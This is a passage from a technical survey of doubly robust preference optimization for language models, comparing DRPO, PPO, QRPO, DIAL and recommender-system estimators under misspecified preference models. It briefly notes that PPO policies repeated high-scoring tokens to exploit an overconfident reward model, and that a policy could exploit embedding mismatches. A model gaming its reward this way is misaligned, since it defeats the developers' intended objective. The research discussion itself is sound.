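But DRPO-BT and PPO also maximize different rewards. PPO maximizes the raw score, while DRPO-BT maximizes the probability of beating a logged response, which levels off as the score rises. If a fresh response scores 3 points above the logged one, adding another 3 points increases PPO's reward by 3 but DRPO-BT's by only 0.045. A policy trained with DRPO-BT thus gains little from extreme scores, which are often the reward model's mistakes. On the dialogue task, PPO tended to repeat high-scoring tokens when the reward model was overconfident,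 so Xu and colleagues switched to one trained for only one epoch. The bounded reward, rather than the importance weights, could explain much of DRPO-BT's advantage.

DRPO-GPM and DRPO-BT use the same weighted correction, so the difference between them comes from the preference model. Xu and colleagues trained both preference models on the same data and from the same base model, so extra data can't explain DRPO-GPM's lead on dialogue.

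They interpret the summarization result as evidence of robustness to wrong propensities, since they consider the $\hat\mu$ for that task misspecified. This is consistent with the theory if the preference model was accurate, but the result could also have come entirely from the preference model, with the correction contributing nothing.

Xu and colleagues report no ablation that removes the weighted correction. Setting it to zero would leave a policy-gradient method that maximizes the predicted chance of beating a logged response. If that method did as well as DRPO, the gains would come from fresh sampling and the preference model. A second run could keep the correction but set all weights to 1. This would show whether the ratios matter, or whether it is enough to raise the probability of winners and lower that of losers wherever the preference model is wrong. Both runs would need only small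 changes to the public code.

### Stated limits and later work

Besides the high variance of the weights, the main limitation Xu and colleagues name is that they lacked the hardware to train substantially larger models. They suggest that future work compare policies with arbitrary opponents, not only with the behavior policy.

Later papers have discussed the method more than they have tested it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey from April 2026 (not the textbook of the same name), presents DRPO as a leading example of optimizing preferences directly. It repeats the result that DRPO's regret depends on the product of two errors, but does not replicate the experiments.

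*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) keeps the assumption of a single underlying score but doesn't require the developer to know how score differences translate into preference probabilities. One of its three training methods uses an orthogonalized loss, which reduces the effect of errors in an auxiliary model. This construction comes from the same statistical tradition as doubly robust estimation. The experiments with Qwen3 and UltraFeedback are a proof of concept.

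*OTROPE* (2026) discusses the limitations of doubly robust estimators that use density ratios for language models and proposes a method based on optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible. The method evaluates a given policy but doesn't train one, so it doesn't show whether the weighted correction improves training.

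## When the Bradley–Terry model is wrong

Xu and colleagues prove DRPO's main regret bound without assuming the Bradley–Terry model. That model can fail when people's preferences form cycles, annotators disagree, or votes contain errors unrelated to the score gap. Even if preferences follow the model, the reward network may be too limited to represent the scores.

With the doubly robust correction, the estimate of total preference converges to the share of votes that the target policy would win against the behavior policy. The correction doesn't recover a true reward, and none exists if preferences are cyclic.

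### A cycle of preferences

Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 0.8. No scores can reproduce this, because each response would need a higher score than the next one around the circle. Total preference still has a definite value. If the behavior policy produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a policy that always answers C has a total preference of

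$$0.6\times0.8+0.3\times0.2+0.1\times0.5=0.59.$$

The table gives the values for three behavior policies. The last column shows the Bradley–Terry scores that minimize the logistic loss on pairs drawn from each policy, shifted so that they average zero.

| Behavior policy (A, B, C) | Total preference of A, B, C | Fitted scores of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.56, 0.35, 0.59 | 0.26, −0.64, 0.38 |
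| 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.59, 0.56, 0.35 | 0.38, 0.26, −0.64 |
| Equal | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 0, 0 |

Nobody's preferences have changed, but the best response is C in the first row and A in the second because total preference depends on who produced the data.

The fitted scores rank the responses in the same order as total preference, and this is no coincidence. If the score of every response can vary freely, the minimum of the logistic loss satisfies, for each response $y$,

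$$\sum_{y'}\mu(y')\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)=\sum_{y'}\mu(y')\,p^*(y\succ y').$$

The left side is the fitted model's prediction of the total preference of $y$, and the right side is the true value. In the first row, the model predicts a 53 percent chance that C beats A (the true chance is 80 percent) and a 74 percent chance that C beats B (the true chance is 20 percent), yet the average is exactly 0.59. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* relies on the related result that standard preference training emulates the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks candidates by their average win rate.

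With unlimited votes, a flexible reward model and independent pairs from the behavior policy, the direct method gives the right total preference for every target policy, even if the preferences contain cycles, so it needs no correction. The correction becomes useful when the preference model was trained on a different mix of pairs. For example, if people compared the three pairs equally often, all the fitted scores are zero, and the direct method gives 0.50 for the policy that always answers C. Correcting this estimate with votes on pairs from the first behavior policy, with a weight of 10 on C, brings it back to 0.59.

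### Disagreement, noise and limited networks

The same equation holds when annotators disagree, with $p^*$ as the share of annotators who would vote for a response. But suppose three of five annotators rank three responses in the order D, E, F, and the other two rank them E, F, D. D beats both E and F with 60 percent of the vote, but E beats F unanimously. Against a behavior policy that produces all three equally often, E has a total preference of 0.63 and D only 0.57. A perfect estimate would lead the developer to train for E, even though most annotators prefer D. The correction can remove an error in the estimated vote share, but it doesn't determine how much each annotator's vote should count.

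Errors in the votes change what the estimate converges to. If the true total preference is 0.70 and annotators press the wrong button 10 percent of the time, even a perfect doubly robust estimate will converge to $0.1+0.8\times0.70=0.66$. Random errors like these don't change which policy is best, but errors that favor long answers could.

Xu and colleagues suggest that DRPO would do better on the HH data with the noise-aware preference model of the robust DPO variants. That change alone shouldn't be enough if the propensities are right and the weights unclipped, because the weighted correction adds back the difference between the noisy votes and the model's clean predictions as if it were model error. This moves the estimate back to 0.66. The developer would also have to adjust the votes, for example by replacing $z$ with $(z-0.1)/0.8$, which requires knowing the error rate.

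The correction is most clearly useful when people's preferences follow true scores but the reward network is too limited to adjust each response's score separately. The network's predictions can then be wrong even on average. Correct propensities remove the bias in total preference but increase variance, as described earlier.

Even when the Bradley–Terry model is correct, total preference and reward are different quantities. Suppose every response from the behavior policy has a true score of 0. One policy always scores 1, while a second scores 4 half the time and −1 otherwise. The second has the higher average reward (1.5 against 1), but the first has the higher total preference (0.73 against 0.63). Xu and colleagues point out that both objectives have the same optimum under the Bradley–Terry model, which is true if the policy can learn the best response to every prompt and there is no KL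 penalty.

### Is total preference the right objective?

Total preference is meaningful whatever people's preferences look like, because it is the share of comparisons the policy would win. A developer can check it by collecting votes. If the behavior policy is the product people already use, total preference also measures whether people prefer the new model to the old one, which is what matters before a release.

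But in most preference datasets, the opponent depends on how the data happened to be collected. Nobody chose UltraFeedback's pool of 17 models as the standard that a new policy should beat. The mix of models in such a pool can decide which response wins. If the pool produced only D and E, in equal amounts, D would win by 0.55 to 0.45. Adding a weak model that often writes F puts E ahead, even though annotators' preferences between D and E haven't changed. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) raises both objections to standard preference training: it can fail to choose a response that beats every other one (a *Condorcet winner*), and irrelevant alternatives can change its choice.

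Collecting new data doesn't necessarily help. In the cycle, suppose a developer trains the policy to answer C and then gathers comparisons among its new responses. The developer will find that B beats C, then in the next round that A beats B, and in the round after that C beats A again.

The goal of *Nash learning* is instead a policy that no opponent beats more than half the time. In the cycle, this policy gives each response a third of the time. In the example with D, E and F, it always gives D. Neither result depends on the behavior policy. Voting theorists call such a policy a maximal lottery, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proposes it as a goal for alignment.

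Nash learning is harder to do with old data, however. Both responses in a comparison have to come from policies other than the behavior policy, so each vote needs a weight for the whole pair, which greatly reduces the effective sample size. Xu and colleagues contrast their work with Nash learning on similar grounds, because they study how to estimate preferences efficiently from data, while that literature mostly studies how to compute the equilibrium.

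It isn't clear how often the choice of objective matters in practice. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that preferences without a Condorcet winner must contain a cycle, but a winner can also exist when there are cycles among the other responses. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) finds that GPT-4 beat every other selected model in Chatbot Arena data, although the preferences violated stricter assumptions such as a total ordering. Nash learning would pick GPT-4 there. This result is about whole models, though, and preferences between individual responses to a prompt may be different.

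### Choosing the target before fitting

When the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, fitting it amounts to a projection onto the closest scores, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. This is why the fitted scores of A, B and C changed with the behavior policy. The sampling procedure therefore determines what a developer's reported scores measure.

Frauen and colleagues reverse the order. They first define a ranking score as a formula in the true preference probabilities, and only then estimate it, with the weighted correction described earlier. They consider three formulas:

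- The *Bradley–Terry projection* finds the scores whose differences best match the log-odds of every pair, with all pairs counting equally. In the cycle it gives three scores of zero, whichever pairs people happened to compare, as long as every pair had some chance of selection.
- The *Borda score* is a model's average win rate against the others.
- *Rank centrality* imagines a person who keeps switching from one model to another, more often to models that tend to beat the current one. A model's score is the share of time the person spends on it in the long run.

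These definitions measure different things, so they can disagree even with perfect data. In the example with D, E and F, the Borda score ranks E first (0.70 to D's 0.60), while rank centrality ranks D first (0.43 to E's 0.35). The projection is undefined there because E never loses to F, which makes the log-odds infinite. On the Arena conversations, the projection differed more from the published ranking than the other two scores did.

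In a simulation by Frauen and colleagues, dropping the Bradley–Terry assumption made a corrected estimator less accurate when preferences followed the model and more accurate when they departed from it.

This approach suits a leaderboard with 20 models. For texts, nobody would want every possible response to count equally, so the developer has to choose which responses to use as opponents. If these differ from the opponents in the dataset, the second response in each pair needs a weight too.

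### When both models are somewhat wrong

Double robustness gives no guarantee if the preference model and the propensities are both wrong, which is usually the case. Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, tested whether two fairly good models would still give a fairly good estimate, using a missing-data problem with the same structure.

In their simulation, the goal is to estimate the average of an outcome that is missing for half the people. The true average is 210, but the average of the recorded outcomes is only 200. The outcome and the probability of recording it both depend on four hidden variables, and the analyst sees only distorted versions of them. Ordinary regressions on the distorted variables look trustworthy. In a sample of 200, the outcome model explained 81 percent of the variance, and each model's fitted values had a correlation of about 0.9 with those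 of the corresponding correct model. The table gives root mean squared errors over 1,000 simulated datasets.

| Estimator | Outcome model | Propensity model | 200 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression alone | Wrong | – | 3.26 | 1.72 |
| Self-normalized weighting alone | – | Wrong | 8.35 | 12.10 |
| Doubly robust | Correct | Correct | 2.48 | 1.17 |
| Doubly robust | Wrong | Correct | 3.28 | 1.75 |
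| Doubly robust | Correct | Wrong | 2.48 | 1.49 |
| Doubly robust | Wrong | Wrong | 12.96 | 157.21 |

With both models wrong and 1,000 people, the doubly robust estimator's error was 157, about 90 times that of regression alone. The error also grew with sample size, probably because a larger sample is more likely to include someone with a recorded outcome and a tiny estimated propensity. A few datasets with very large errors account for much of the 157, but the median error was also worse, at 5.32 against 1.15 for regression. Other doubly robust estimators, such as ones with self-normalized or coarsened weights, did better, but none beat regression. Kang and Schafer conclude that "two wrong models are not better than one" in at least some settings.

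Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007), in *Comment*, blamed highly variable weights. When they reran the simulation, one dataset contained a person whose outcome was recorded despite an estimated propensity below 1 in 17,000. They also swapped the roles of the recorded and missing outcomes, and regression then did worse than every doubly robust estimator Kang and Schafer had tried. They think that no single estimator is adequate with such weights, and that an analyst should either vary the models and report how much the answer changes or not attempt an estimate. They also prefer doubly robust estimators whose estimates always stay within the range of possible outcomes, even if this introduces some bias.

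Tan (2007), in a separate *Comment*, explains that regression can extrapolate to people unlike those in the data without any sign that it is doing so, whereas large weights at least make the uncertainty visible. Tsiatis and Davidian (2007), in a third *Comment*, suggest a hybrid that uses the outcome model alone where the estimated propensity is below some threshold and the doubly robust formula elsewhere. For preference data, this would mean dropping the correction for responses with very large weights, whereas DRPO keeps the correction and caps the weights.

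Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Rejoinder*, deny that they were recommending regression for routine use. Their regression was not even approximately right, but it did well because its errors for the people with missing outcomes nearly canceled. They also reply to Tan's variant of the simulation, in which regression fails. A plot of the outcome model's errors against the estimated propensities revealed the problem, and adding a flexible function of the propensity to the outcome model reduced the error to 1.27 for 1,000 people, without weighting.

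A developer could borrow that diagnostic by plotting the preference model's errors on held-out votes against the log importance weight. If the errors trend up or down as the weight rises, the preference model is probably worse on the responses that the target policy favors. The plot uses the propensities without multiplying anything by them, so a weight that is wrong by a factor of 20 does little harm.

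If anything, the simulation understates the difficulty for language models, because its propensities come from a logistic regression on four variables, and the propensities of long texts are much harder to estimate. But unlike most statisticians with missing outcomes, a developer can sample new responses from the target policy and ask people to compare them with the logged ones. Four hundred independent votes would estimate total preference with a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points, without propensities or a preference model.

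Some newer estimators do come with a guarantee that holds even when their models are poor. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) combines expensive true labels with cheaper preference votes and free predictions from AI models. It proves that its method is never worse than a natural baseline, even when the auxiliary models are badly estimated. However, the algorithm randomly chooses which items people will label, so the propensities are known. The guarantee doesn't extend to a dataset whose propensities someone has to reconstruct afterward.

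### General preference models and real votes

A general preference model can give each response a vector instead of a single score. In two dimensions, the log-odds that $y$ beats $y'$ can be

$$v_1(y)\,v_2(y')-v_2(y)\,v_1(y').$$

If every vector has the form $(r,1)$, this reduces to $r(y)-r(y')$, which is the Bradley–Terry model. Three vectors of length 1.27 spaced 120 degrees apart reproduce the cycle exactly, with a probability of 0.8 for each pair.

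Such a model predicts individual comparisons better when there are cycles. It doesn't change the objective, though, and total preference still depends on the behavior policy. It also may not improve the estimate of total preference, because a flexible Bradley–Terry model fitted to the right pairs already gets that right. Nash learning could benefit more, since it needs accurate probabilities for every pair.

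DRPO did better on dialogue with a general preference model than with Bradley–Terry, but evidence from human votes suggests that the benefit may usually be small. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models and found that people systematically judge closely related models more decisively than Bradley–Terry scores imply. The log-odds are 1.37 times as large as predicted for two versions of the same model, 1.26 times for different sizes of one generation, and 1.12 times for other models from the same company. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7 percent of its decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models imply 60.3 percent.

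This is probably because near-copies share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so people compare them on the few details that differ. A single score per model can't represent this.

Still, the practical effect on the leaderboard is small. A factor of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate from 55 to 57 percent. Correcting for family relationships left the ranking almost unchanged, because about 89 percent of the votes are between unrelated models. A general preference model with four parameters per model predicted new votes barely better than Bradley–Terry, and it did worse on pairs of models absent from its training data. A correction with only six extra parameters beat the general model, mostly by predicting ties better.

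Bakshi and colleagues caution that a misfit found when comparing whole models need not carry over to reward models, which score one answer to one prompt. But two responses sampled from the same policy are also near-copies. In the human votes on summaries behind the TL;DR experiments, pairs from the same policy had log-odds 1.17 times as large as expected (95 percent interval 1.08 to 1.24), though the effect did not appear in the training portion alone. If the effect is real, a reward model trained on a mixture of same-policy and cross-model pairs would underestimate the differences between a policy's own responses, which reinforcement learning uses.

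## What carries over from recommender systems

Importance-weighted and doubly robust corrections worked well in recommender systems, but the conditions there only partly hold for language models. A streaming service has ratings only for films people chose to watch, and people mostly watch films they expect to like. Low ratings are therefore rare in the data, and a model trained on that data can be badly wrong about the films people avoided.

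Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, correct for this with propensities. Here the propensity $p_{ui}$ is the probability that the data contain user $u$'s rating of item $i$. Let $e_{ui}$ be the error of a model's predicted rating, such as its squared difference from the true one. The goal is the average error over all $U$ users and $I$ items, and the inverse-propensity estimate of it is

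$$\frac{1}{UI}\sum_{(u,i)\ \text{rated}}\frac{e_{ui}}{p_{ui}}.$$

Each rating appears with probability $p_{ui}$ and counts $1/p_{ui}$ times when it does appear, so the estimate is right on average. For example, a rating that had a 1 percent chance of appearing counts 100 times.

To test this, Schnabel and colleagues filled in a complete table of ratings for 944 users and 1,683 films, then revealed about 5 percent of it, favoring high ratings. They compared two sets of predictions: the first gave five stars to some films whose true rating was one, and the second gave five stars to the same number of films whose true rating was four. The true average errors were 0.102 stars for the first set and 0.026 for the second. The unweighted estimates were 0.011 and 0.173, which made the first set look more accurate, while the weighted estimates matched the true values to three decimals.

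Weighting also helped on real data. The Yahoo music dataset has over 300,000 ratings of songs that users picked themselves, plus a test set in which 5,400 users each rated 10 random songs. Weighting the training loss cut the mean squared error on the random songs from 1.891 to 0.989. On the smaller Coat dataset, for which 290 paid workers rated coats in a mock online store, the error fell from 1.202 to 1.093.

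Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Doubly Robust Joint Learning for Recommendation on Data Missing Not at Random*, add an *imputation model*, which predicts the error $\hat e_{ui}$ for every user and item, rated or not. With $o_{ui}=1$ for rated pairs and 0 for the rest, the doubly robust loss is

$$\frac{1}{UI}\sum_{u,i}\left[\hat e_{ui}+\frac{o_{ui}\,(e_{ui}-\hat e_{ui})}{\hat p_{ui}}\right].$$

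As in the estimate of total preference, the method predicts a value for every case and uses the weighted data to correct the average error of those predictions. The rating model's errors change as it trains, so joint learning alternates between updating the rating model and updating the imputation model. The method beat earlier ones on four real datasets.

### Small propensities and wrong imputations

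The doubly robust loss has a bias of

$$\frac{1}{UI}\left|\sum_{u,i}\frac{\hat p_{ui}-p_{ui}}{\hat p_{ui}}\,(e_{ui}-\hat e_{ui})\right|.$$

If a rating has a true propensity of 0.01 and the developer estimates 0.001, the fraction is −9, so that pair's imputation error counts nine times. Li, Zheng and Wu (2022) point out in *StableDR* that both the bias and the variance grow without limit as estimated propensities approach zero. Propensities near zero are common because most catalogues contain many items that few people rate. The imputation model is also a weak point because it learns from rated items and has to extrapolate to unrated ones.

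Li and colleagues compared the methods on three kinds of rating model. The table gives mean squared errors on randomly chosen items for two of them, matrix factorization and a neural network. The scale differs from that of Schnabel and colleagues.

| Training loss | Coat, factorization | Coat, neural | Yahoo, factorization | Yahoo, neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 0.2428 | 0.2050 | 0.2500 | 0.3215 |
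| Inverse propensity | 0.2316 | 0.2042 | 0.2194 | 0.1777 |
| Self-normalized | 0.2333 | 0.1904 | 0.1931 | 0.1694 |
| Doubly robust, joint learning | 0.2254 | 0.2115 | 0.2194 | 0.2452 |
| StableDR | 0.2159 | 0.1896 | 0.2090 | 0.1664 |

Joint learning did worse than no correction when used with the neural model on Coat, and it did worse than plain self-normalized weights in three of the four columns. Double robustness therefore didn't guarantee better predictions even in the setting it came from. On Yahoo with matrix factorization, self-normalized weights had a lower squared error than Li and colleagues' own method, although they write that their method was best on every metric.

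StableDR chooses the propensities so that the weighted average of the imputed errors over rated items equals their plain average over all items:

$$\frac{\sum_{\text{rated}}\hat e_{ui}/\hat p_{ui}}{\sum_{\text{rated}}1/\hat p_{ui}}=\frac{1}{UI}\sum_{u,i}\hat e_{ui}.$$

It then uses these propensities in an ordinary self-normalized average of the observed errors. If the imputed errors are correct, the constraint makes this average correct too. If the propensities are correct, the constraint holds automatically in large samples. The estimate stays within the range of the observed errors, however small a propensity becomes.

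A language model developer could impose the same constraint, using the preference model's predictions in place of the imputed errors and computing the right-hand side from fresh responses. This would fix some errors in the weights, but it wouldn't help with kinds of responses missing from the dataset, because a weighted average of observed votes contains no information about them.

Other variants address the same two weaknesses. *Enhanced Doubly Robust Learning for Debiasing Post-Click Conversion Rate Estimation* (Guo, Zou and colleagues, 2021) reduces the variance while keeping double robustness. *TDR-CL* (2022) targets the case where both models are inaccurate, which it describes as the usual one in practice. *Doubly Calibrated Estimator for Recommendation on Data Missing Not At Random* (Kweon, 2024) calibrates both models. For propensities, calibration means, for example, that about 1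 percent of the pairs with an estimated propensity of 1 percent appear in the data. Nobody could check this for a text with an estimated propensity of $10^{-60}$.

### A catalogue and the space of all texts

Gupta describes recommendation and language model tuning as the same problem, in which a system sees a user or a prompt, picks an item or a text, and receives a reward. The proof of double robustness assumes little more than this, so it holds for both, but it doesn't show that the estimate needs the same amount of data in each.

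Yahoo's dataset covers 1,000 songs, with about 310 ratings per song. By contrast, almost every response in a preference dataset occurs only once, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ possible responses of 100 tokens.

A finite catalogue also caps the importance weights. No policy can pick an item with probability above 1, so an item's weight can't exceed one divided by its propensity. If a service shows every item at least once in 1,000 visits, no weight exceeds 1,000, whatever policy the developer evaluates. In the film experiment of Schnabel and colleagues, the published rating frequencies imply a smallest propensity of about 0.0055, so the largest weight is about 180. The effective sample size is roughly 18 percent of the actual one, compared with 0.03 percent for pairs of 100-token responses under a modest policy difference.

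Unbiasedness carries over to text, but accuracy at a realistic sample size carries over only when the two policies are close. The IMDb test of the doubly robust estimator is consistent with this, since correct propensities did not make up for a bad preference model.

Recommender systems have the same problem when the action is a ranked list instead of one item. In *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior*, Iguchi and Kishimoto (2026) simulated 8,000 logged lists of 14 items each, with a separate reward for every position.

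| Weight for the reward at each position | Squared bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio for the whole list | 0.69 | 796 |
| Ratio for the items up to that position | 2.58 | 50 |
| Ratio for that item alone | 18.0 | 0.006 |
| Ratio for the items that affect the reward | 4.04 | 6.5 |
| The same, doubly robust | 1.02 | 5.6 |

The top three rows correspond to sequence-level, prefix and token-level ratios, and they trade variance for bias in the same way. The last two rows use a learned model of which items in the list affect the user's response to each position. This works because a ranking yields a reward at every position, whereas a preference vote covers the whole response.

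### One probability or hundreds multiplied together

Recommender propensities don't need to be very accurate. Schnabel and colleagues degraded theirs by estimating them from smaller and smaller samples, and the weighted estimates were never worse than the unweighted ones. They argue that estimated propensities need only be better than assuming all ratings are equally likely to appear.

This tolerance doesn't extend to long texts. If a song's propensity is 10 percent too small, its weight is 11 percent too large, but small errors in the token probabilities of a long text compound until the doubly robust correction can do more harm than good. When the developer has to reconstruct the propensities of long responses, the half of the guarantee that relies on correct propensities effectively fails. That half still holds where the probability of the text cancels out, as it does for best-of-$N$ selection.

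Language models are easier in one respect, though. Whether someone watches a film depends on how much they expect to enjoy it, so the propensity of a rating depends on the rating itself, which is missing for unwatched films. To model this dependence in the Yahoo data, Schnabel and colleagues had to set aside 5 percent of the random test ratings. Their alternative, a logistic regression on user and item features, assumes that those features explain who rates what. A language model writes its responses before anyone votes on them, so, given the prompt, the votes can't influence which texts enter the dataset unless someone later removes comparisons because of how people voted, as Anthropic did with weak preferences.

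### Predicting for every item or for a sample

The sum in the doubly robust loss runs over every user-item pair. On the Yahoo data that is 15.4 million predictions, which is feasible because each takes only a few arithmetic operations. Nobody can run a preference model on every possible response, so the developer samples some from the target policy and averages the predictions.

This part of the guarantee holds because the average over a random sample is unbiased and its extra noise is small. Sampling three new responses to each of 10,000 prompts adds at most 0.3 percentage points to the standard error of the predicted total preference. Sampling does take extra computation, since the developer has to generate and score new responses whenever the policy changes.

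### Fixed and moving targets

Training a rating model changes its predictions but not the goal, which counts every user and item equally. So the developer can estimate the propensities once and keep the same weights throughout. The closest counterpart for language models is fitting a reward model, not training a policy. Even there, the goal changes in Ackermann and colleagues' method, because the reward model has to be accurate on whatever the current policy writes.

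For a fixed policy, the guarantee is the same as for recommenders. It is weaker during training because it has to hold for every policy along the way, including those whose responses differ greatly from the ones in the data. Training also shifts the policy toward responses that the preference model overrates, whereas training a rating model doesn't change which songs it is evaluated on. A recommender trained to choose songs could also come to favor overrated ones, but only from among 1,000 songs.

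There is little evidence from training, because Ackermann and colleagues refitted their reward models with weights so compressed that they stayed close to 1, and nobody has run DRPO without its weighted correction.

Recommender guarantees also assume that training and testing involve the same users and items. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Unveiling Extraneous Sampling Bias with Data Missing-Not-At-Random* that when the two sets differ, the usual doubly robust estimator is biased even if the imputed errors and propensities are correct. They also derive a version for new users and items from the same population. Language models nearly always face new prompts. The theory of Xu and colleagues already treats prompts as draws from a population, so new prompts are a problem for it only if they come from a different population.

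### Ratings and comparisons

A rating in a recommender system concerns one item, whereas a preference vote depends on two responses. Estimating total preference requires an importance weight for only one of the two, so the guarantee from recommender systems carries over with no further loss. But refitting a reward model for pairs in which both responses come from the target policy requires multiplying two weights, which greatly reduces the effective sample size.

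Weighting comparisons also requires knowing more about how the data arose. Schnabel and colleagues note that inverse-propensity weighting of ratings needs only the marginal probability of observing each rating. If users who rate one horror film tend to rate them all, the estimate varies more but stays unbiased. But weighting a pair of responses requires their joint propensity, which is hard to recover for datasets such as UltraFeedback.

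### Buying new votes

A streaming service can't easily make people watch random films and rate them, but a language model developer can sample any number of responses from the target policy, for any prompt, and have people or a reward model judge them. These responses need no importance weights because they already come from the target policy's distribution.

With the modest policy difference used earlier, about 93 new votes on the policy's own responses would be roughly as informative as the entire reweighted dataset of Ackermann and colleagues. Collecting new votes is therefore an efficient way to evaluate the policy, but training takes many thousands of comparisons, which start to become outdated as soon as the policy changes.

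Developers who train in rounds accept this cost. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) cites Llama 3, which went through several rounds of DPO. Each round used new responses from the latest model, which also became the new reference policy.

Matrenok and colleagues compared old and regenerated responses. Starting from two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, they trained on UltraFeedback and on Magpie-Air, whose responses come from a stronger model, Llama 8B Instruct. In some runs they kept the dataset's responses, and in others they drew six new ones per prompt from the starting model and used either the best and the worst or a random pair. A reward model, ArmoRM, provided all the labels. They trained 225 models with each of four methods: DPO, two other existing methods, and their own, QRPO.

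Most methods did best with the original responses on Magpie-Air and with regenerated ones on UltraFeedback, probably because the original responses in the two datasets differ in quality. Simply fine-tuning the Llama-based model on the chosen responses raised its length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from 18.1 to 23.0 with Magpie-Air but lowered it to 9.8 with UltraFeedback. Responses from a better model can evidently help more than responses from the right distribution, and importance weights would discount many of the better model's responses.

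Whether regenerated or original responses work better also depends on the strength of the KL penalty. With QRPO on Magpie-Air, regenerated responses worked better at $\beta=0.1$, while the original ones worked better at $\beta=0.003$ and gave the highest reward overall. Matrenok and colleagues warn that such a weak penalty would not be stable in large training pipelines. None of the runs used importance weights, and the regenerated responses came from the starting model instead of the current one, so the results don't show how weighting would compare with resampling.

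QRPO itself avoids weights in another way. It replaces a response's score with its quantile $R_q$, the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher. Quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the normalizing constant that nobody can compute for DPO becomes $Z=\beta(e^{1/\beta}-1)$. QRPO then minimizes

$$\left(R_q(x,y)-\beta\log Z-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2.$$

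The responses can come from any source, because a policy that makes this zero for every response is optimal wherever the data came from. As with the Bradley–Terry fit, this holds only if the policy is flexible enough and the data cover the responses. The quantiles require sampling and scoring 1 to 20 responses per prompt. On UltraFeedback, the Llama-based model scored 49.8 with QRPO and 39.4 with DPO, while the Mistral model scored 38.8 with both.

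### Adapting the reward model without new votes

If new responses are easy to collect but votes are not, a developer can still use the unlabeled responses to adapt the reward model. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) does this with a method called DIAL, which adds two outputs to a language model. One is the usual reward score, trained on labeled comparisons from the source domain. The other is a critic that learns to tell source texts from target texts using their embeddings, the model's internal representations of the texts. Training adjusts the embeddings until the critic can no longer tell source from target, so the reward score learned from source texts should also apply to target texts.

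The critic measures the *Wasserstein distance*, the average distance the points of one distribution must move to match the other. Unlike an importance weight, it stays informative when the two distributions don't overlap. If the reward model's score changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, Wu and Choudhury prove that

$$\text{target error}\;\le\;\text{source error}+\tfrac{K}{2}\,W_1,$$

where $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance between the source and target texts.

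In experiments with a 2-billion-parameter model, DIAL used no labels from the target domain. The table compares it with a reward model trained on source labels alone and one trained on target labels.

| Source → target | Measure | Source labels | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English → Korean, Thai, Chinese | Accuracy | 0.621 | 0.661 | 0.659 |
| Formal → informal posts | Accuracy | 0.671 | 0.703 | 0.727 |
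| Ten examples → full safety dataset | Accuracy | 0.845 | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| Short arguments → long essays | Rank correlation | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

DIAL does best when the content stays the same and the language or style changes. For long essays it closes only about a seventh of the gap.

The theorem offers less protection than it seems to, because it uses the distance between the source and target texts, which training can't change, while DIAL shrinks the distance between their embeddings. The two sets of embeddings can match perfectly even if good target responses are embedded where bad source responses are. A policy in training could exploit such a mismatch, but none of the experiments tested this because their target texts were fixed. A developer adapting to such a policy would have to repeat the adaptation as the policy's responses change.

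### A few human votes to correct many machine labels

The human audit described earlier also works with fresh responses. The developer samples pairs from the target policy and a comparison policy, has a language model judge all of them, and corrects the model's average verdict with human votes on a random subset. Because the developer chooses the subset, this version has the full guarantee that recommender systems have only in controlled experiments.

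The number of human votes saved depends on how predictable individual votes are. Suppose two policies are evenly matched overall and people split 80 to 20 on every pair. Even a perfect judge then explains only 36 percent of the variance in single votes. By the formula for combining human and automatic ratings, 4,000 machine verdicts and about 266 human votes are as precise as 400 human votes alone. This is a useful saving of about a third, but a judge that explains 70 percent of the variance could save two-thirds.

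Dong and colleagues work out how to spend a fixed budget when some human labels cost more than others. People can either provide a true label or, more cheaply, say which of two machine labels is closer to the truth. The method sets the probability of requesting each kind of label for each item. Without some true labels, the estimate converges to the wrong value. Comparisons are worth buying only if they provide enough information for their price. Dong and colleagues tested the method by estimating how hedging relates to politeness in online requests, with machine labels from GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1. The method estimates a statistical quantity and doesn't train a policy.

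### Weights for groups of similar sentences

Much of the variation in sequence-level ratios comes from differences in wording that readers hardly notice. Suppose the behavior policy writes "Yes, it is safe" with probability 0.39 and "Yes, it's safe" with probability 0.01, and the target policy swaps these probabilities. The two sentences get weights of about 0.026 and 39. As a group, they have probability 0.40 under both policies, so their weight is 1. If people like both wordings equally, using the group weight adds no bias and removes a lot of noise.

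Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data*, build a training method, DSO, on this idea. A similarity function $K(y,y')$ compares the embeddings of two sentences, and the weight of a logged sentence $y$ becomes

$$\frac{\sum_{y'}K(y,y')\,\pi(y'\mid x)}{\sum_{y'}K(y,y')\,\mu(y'\mid x)}.$$

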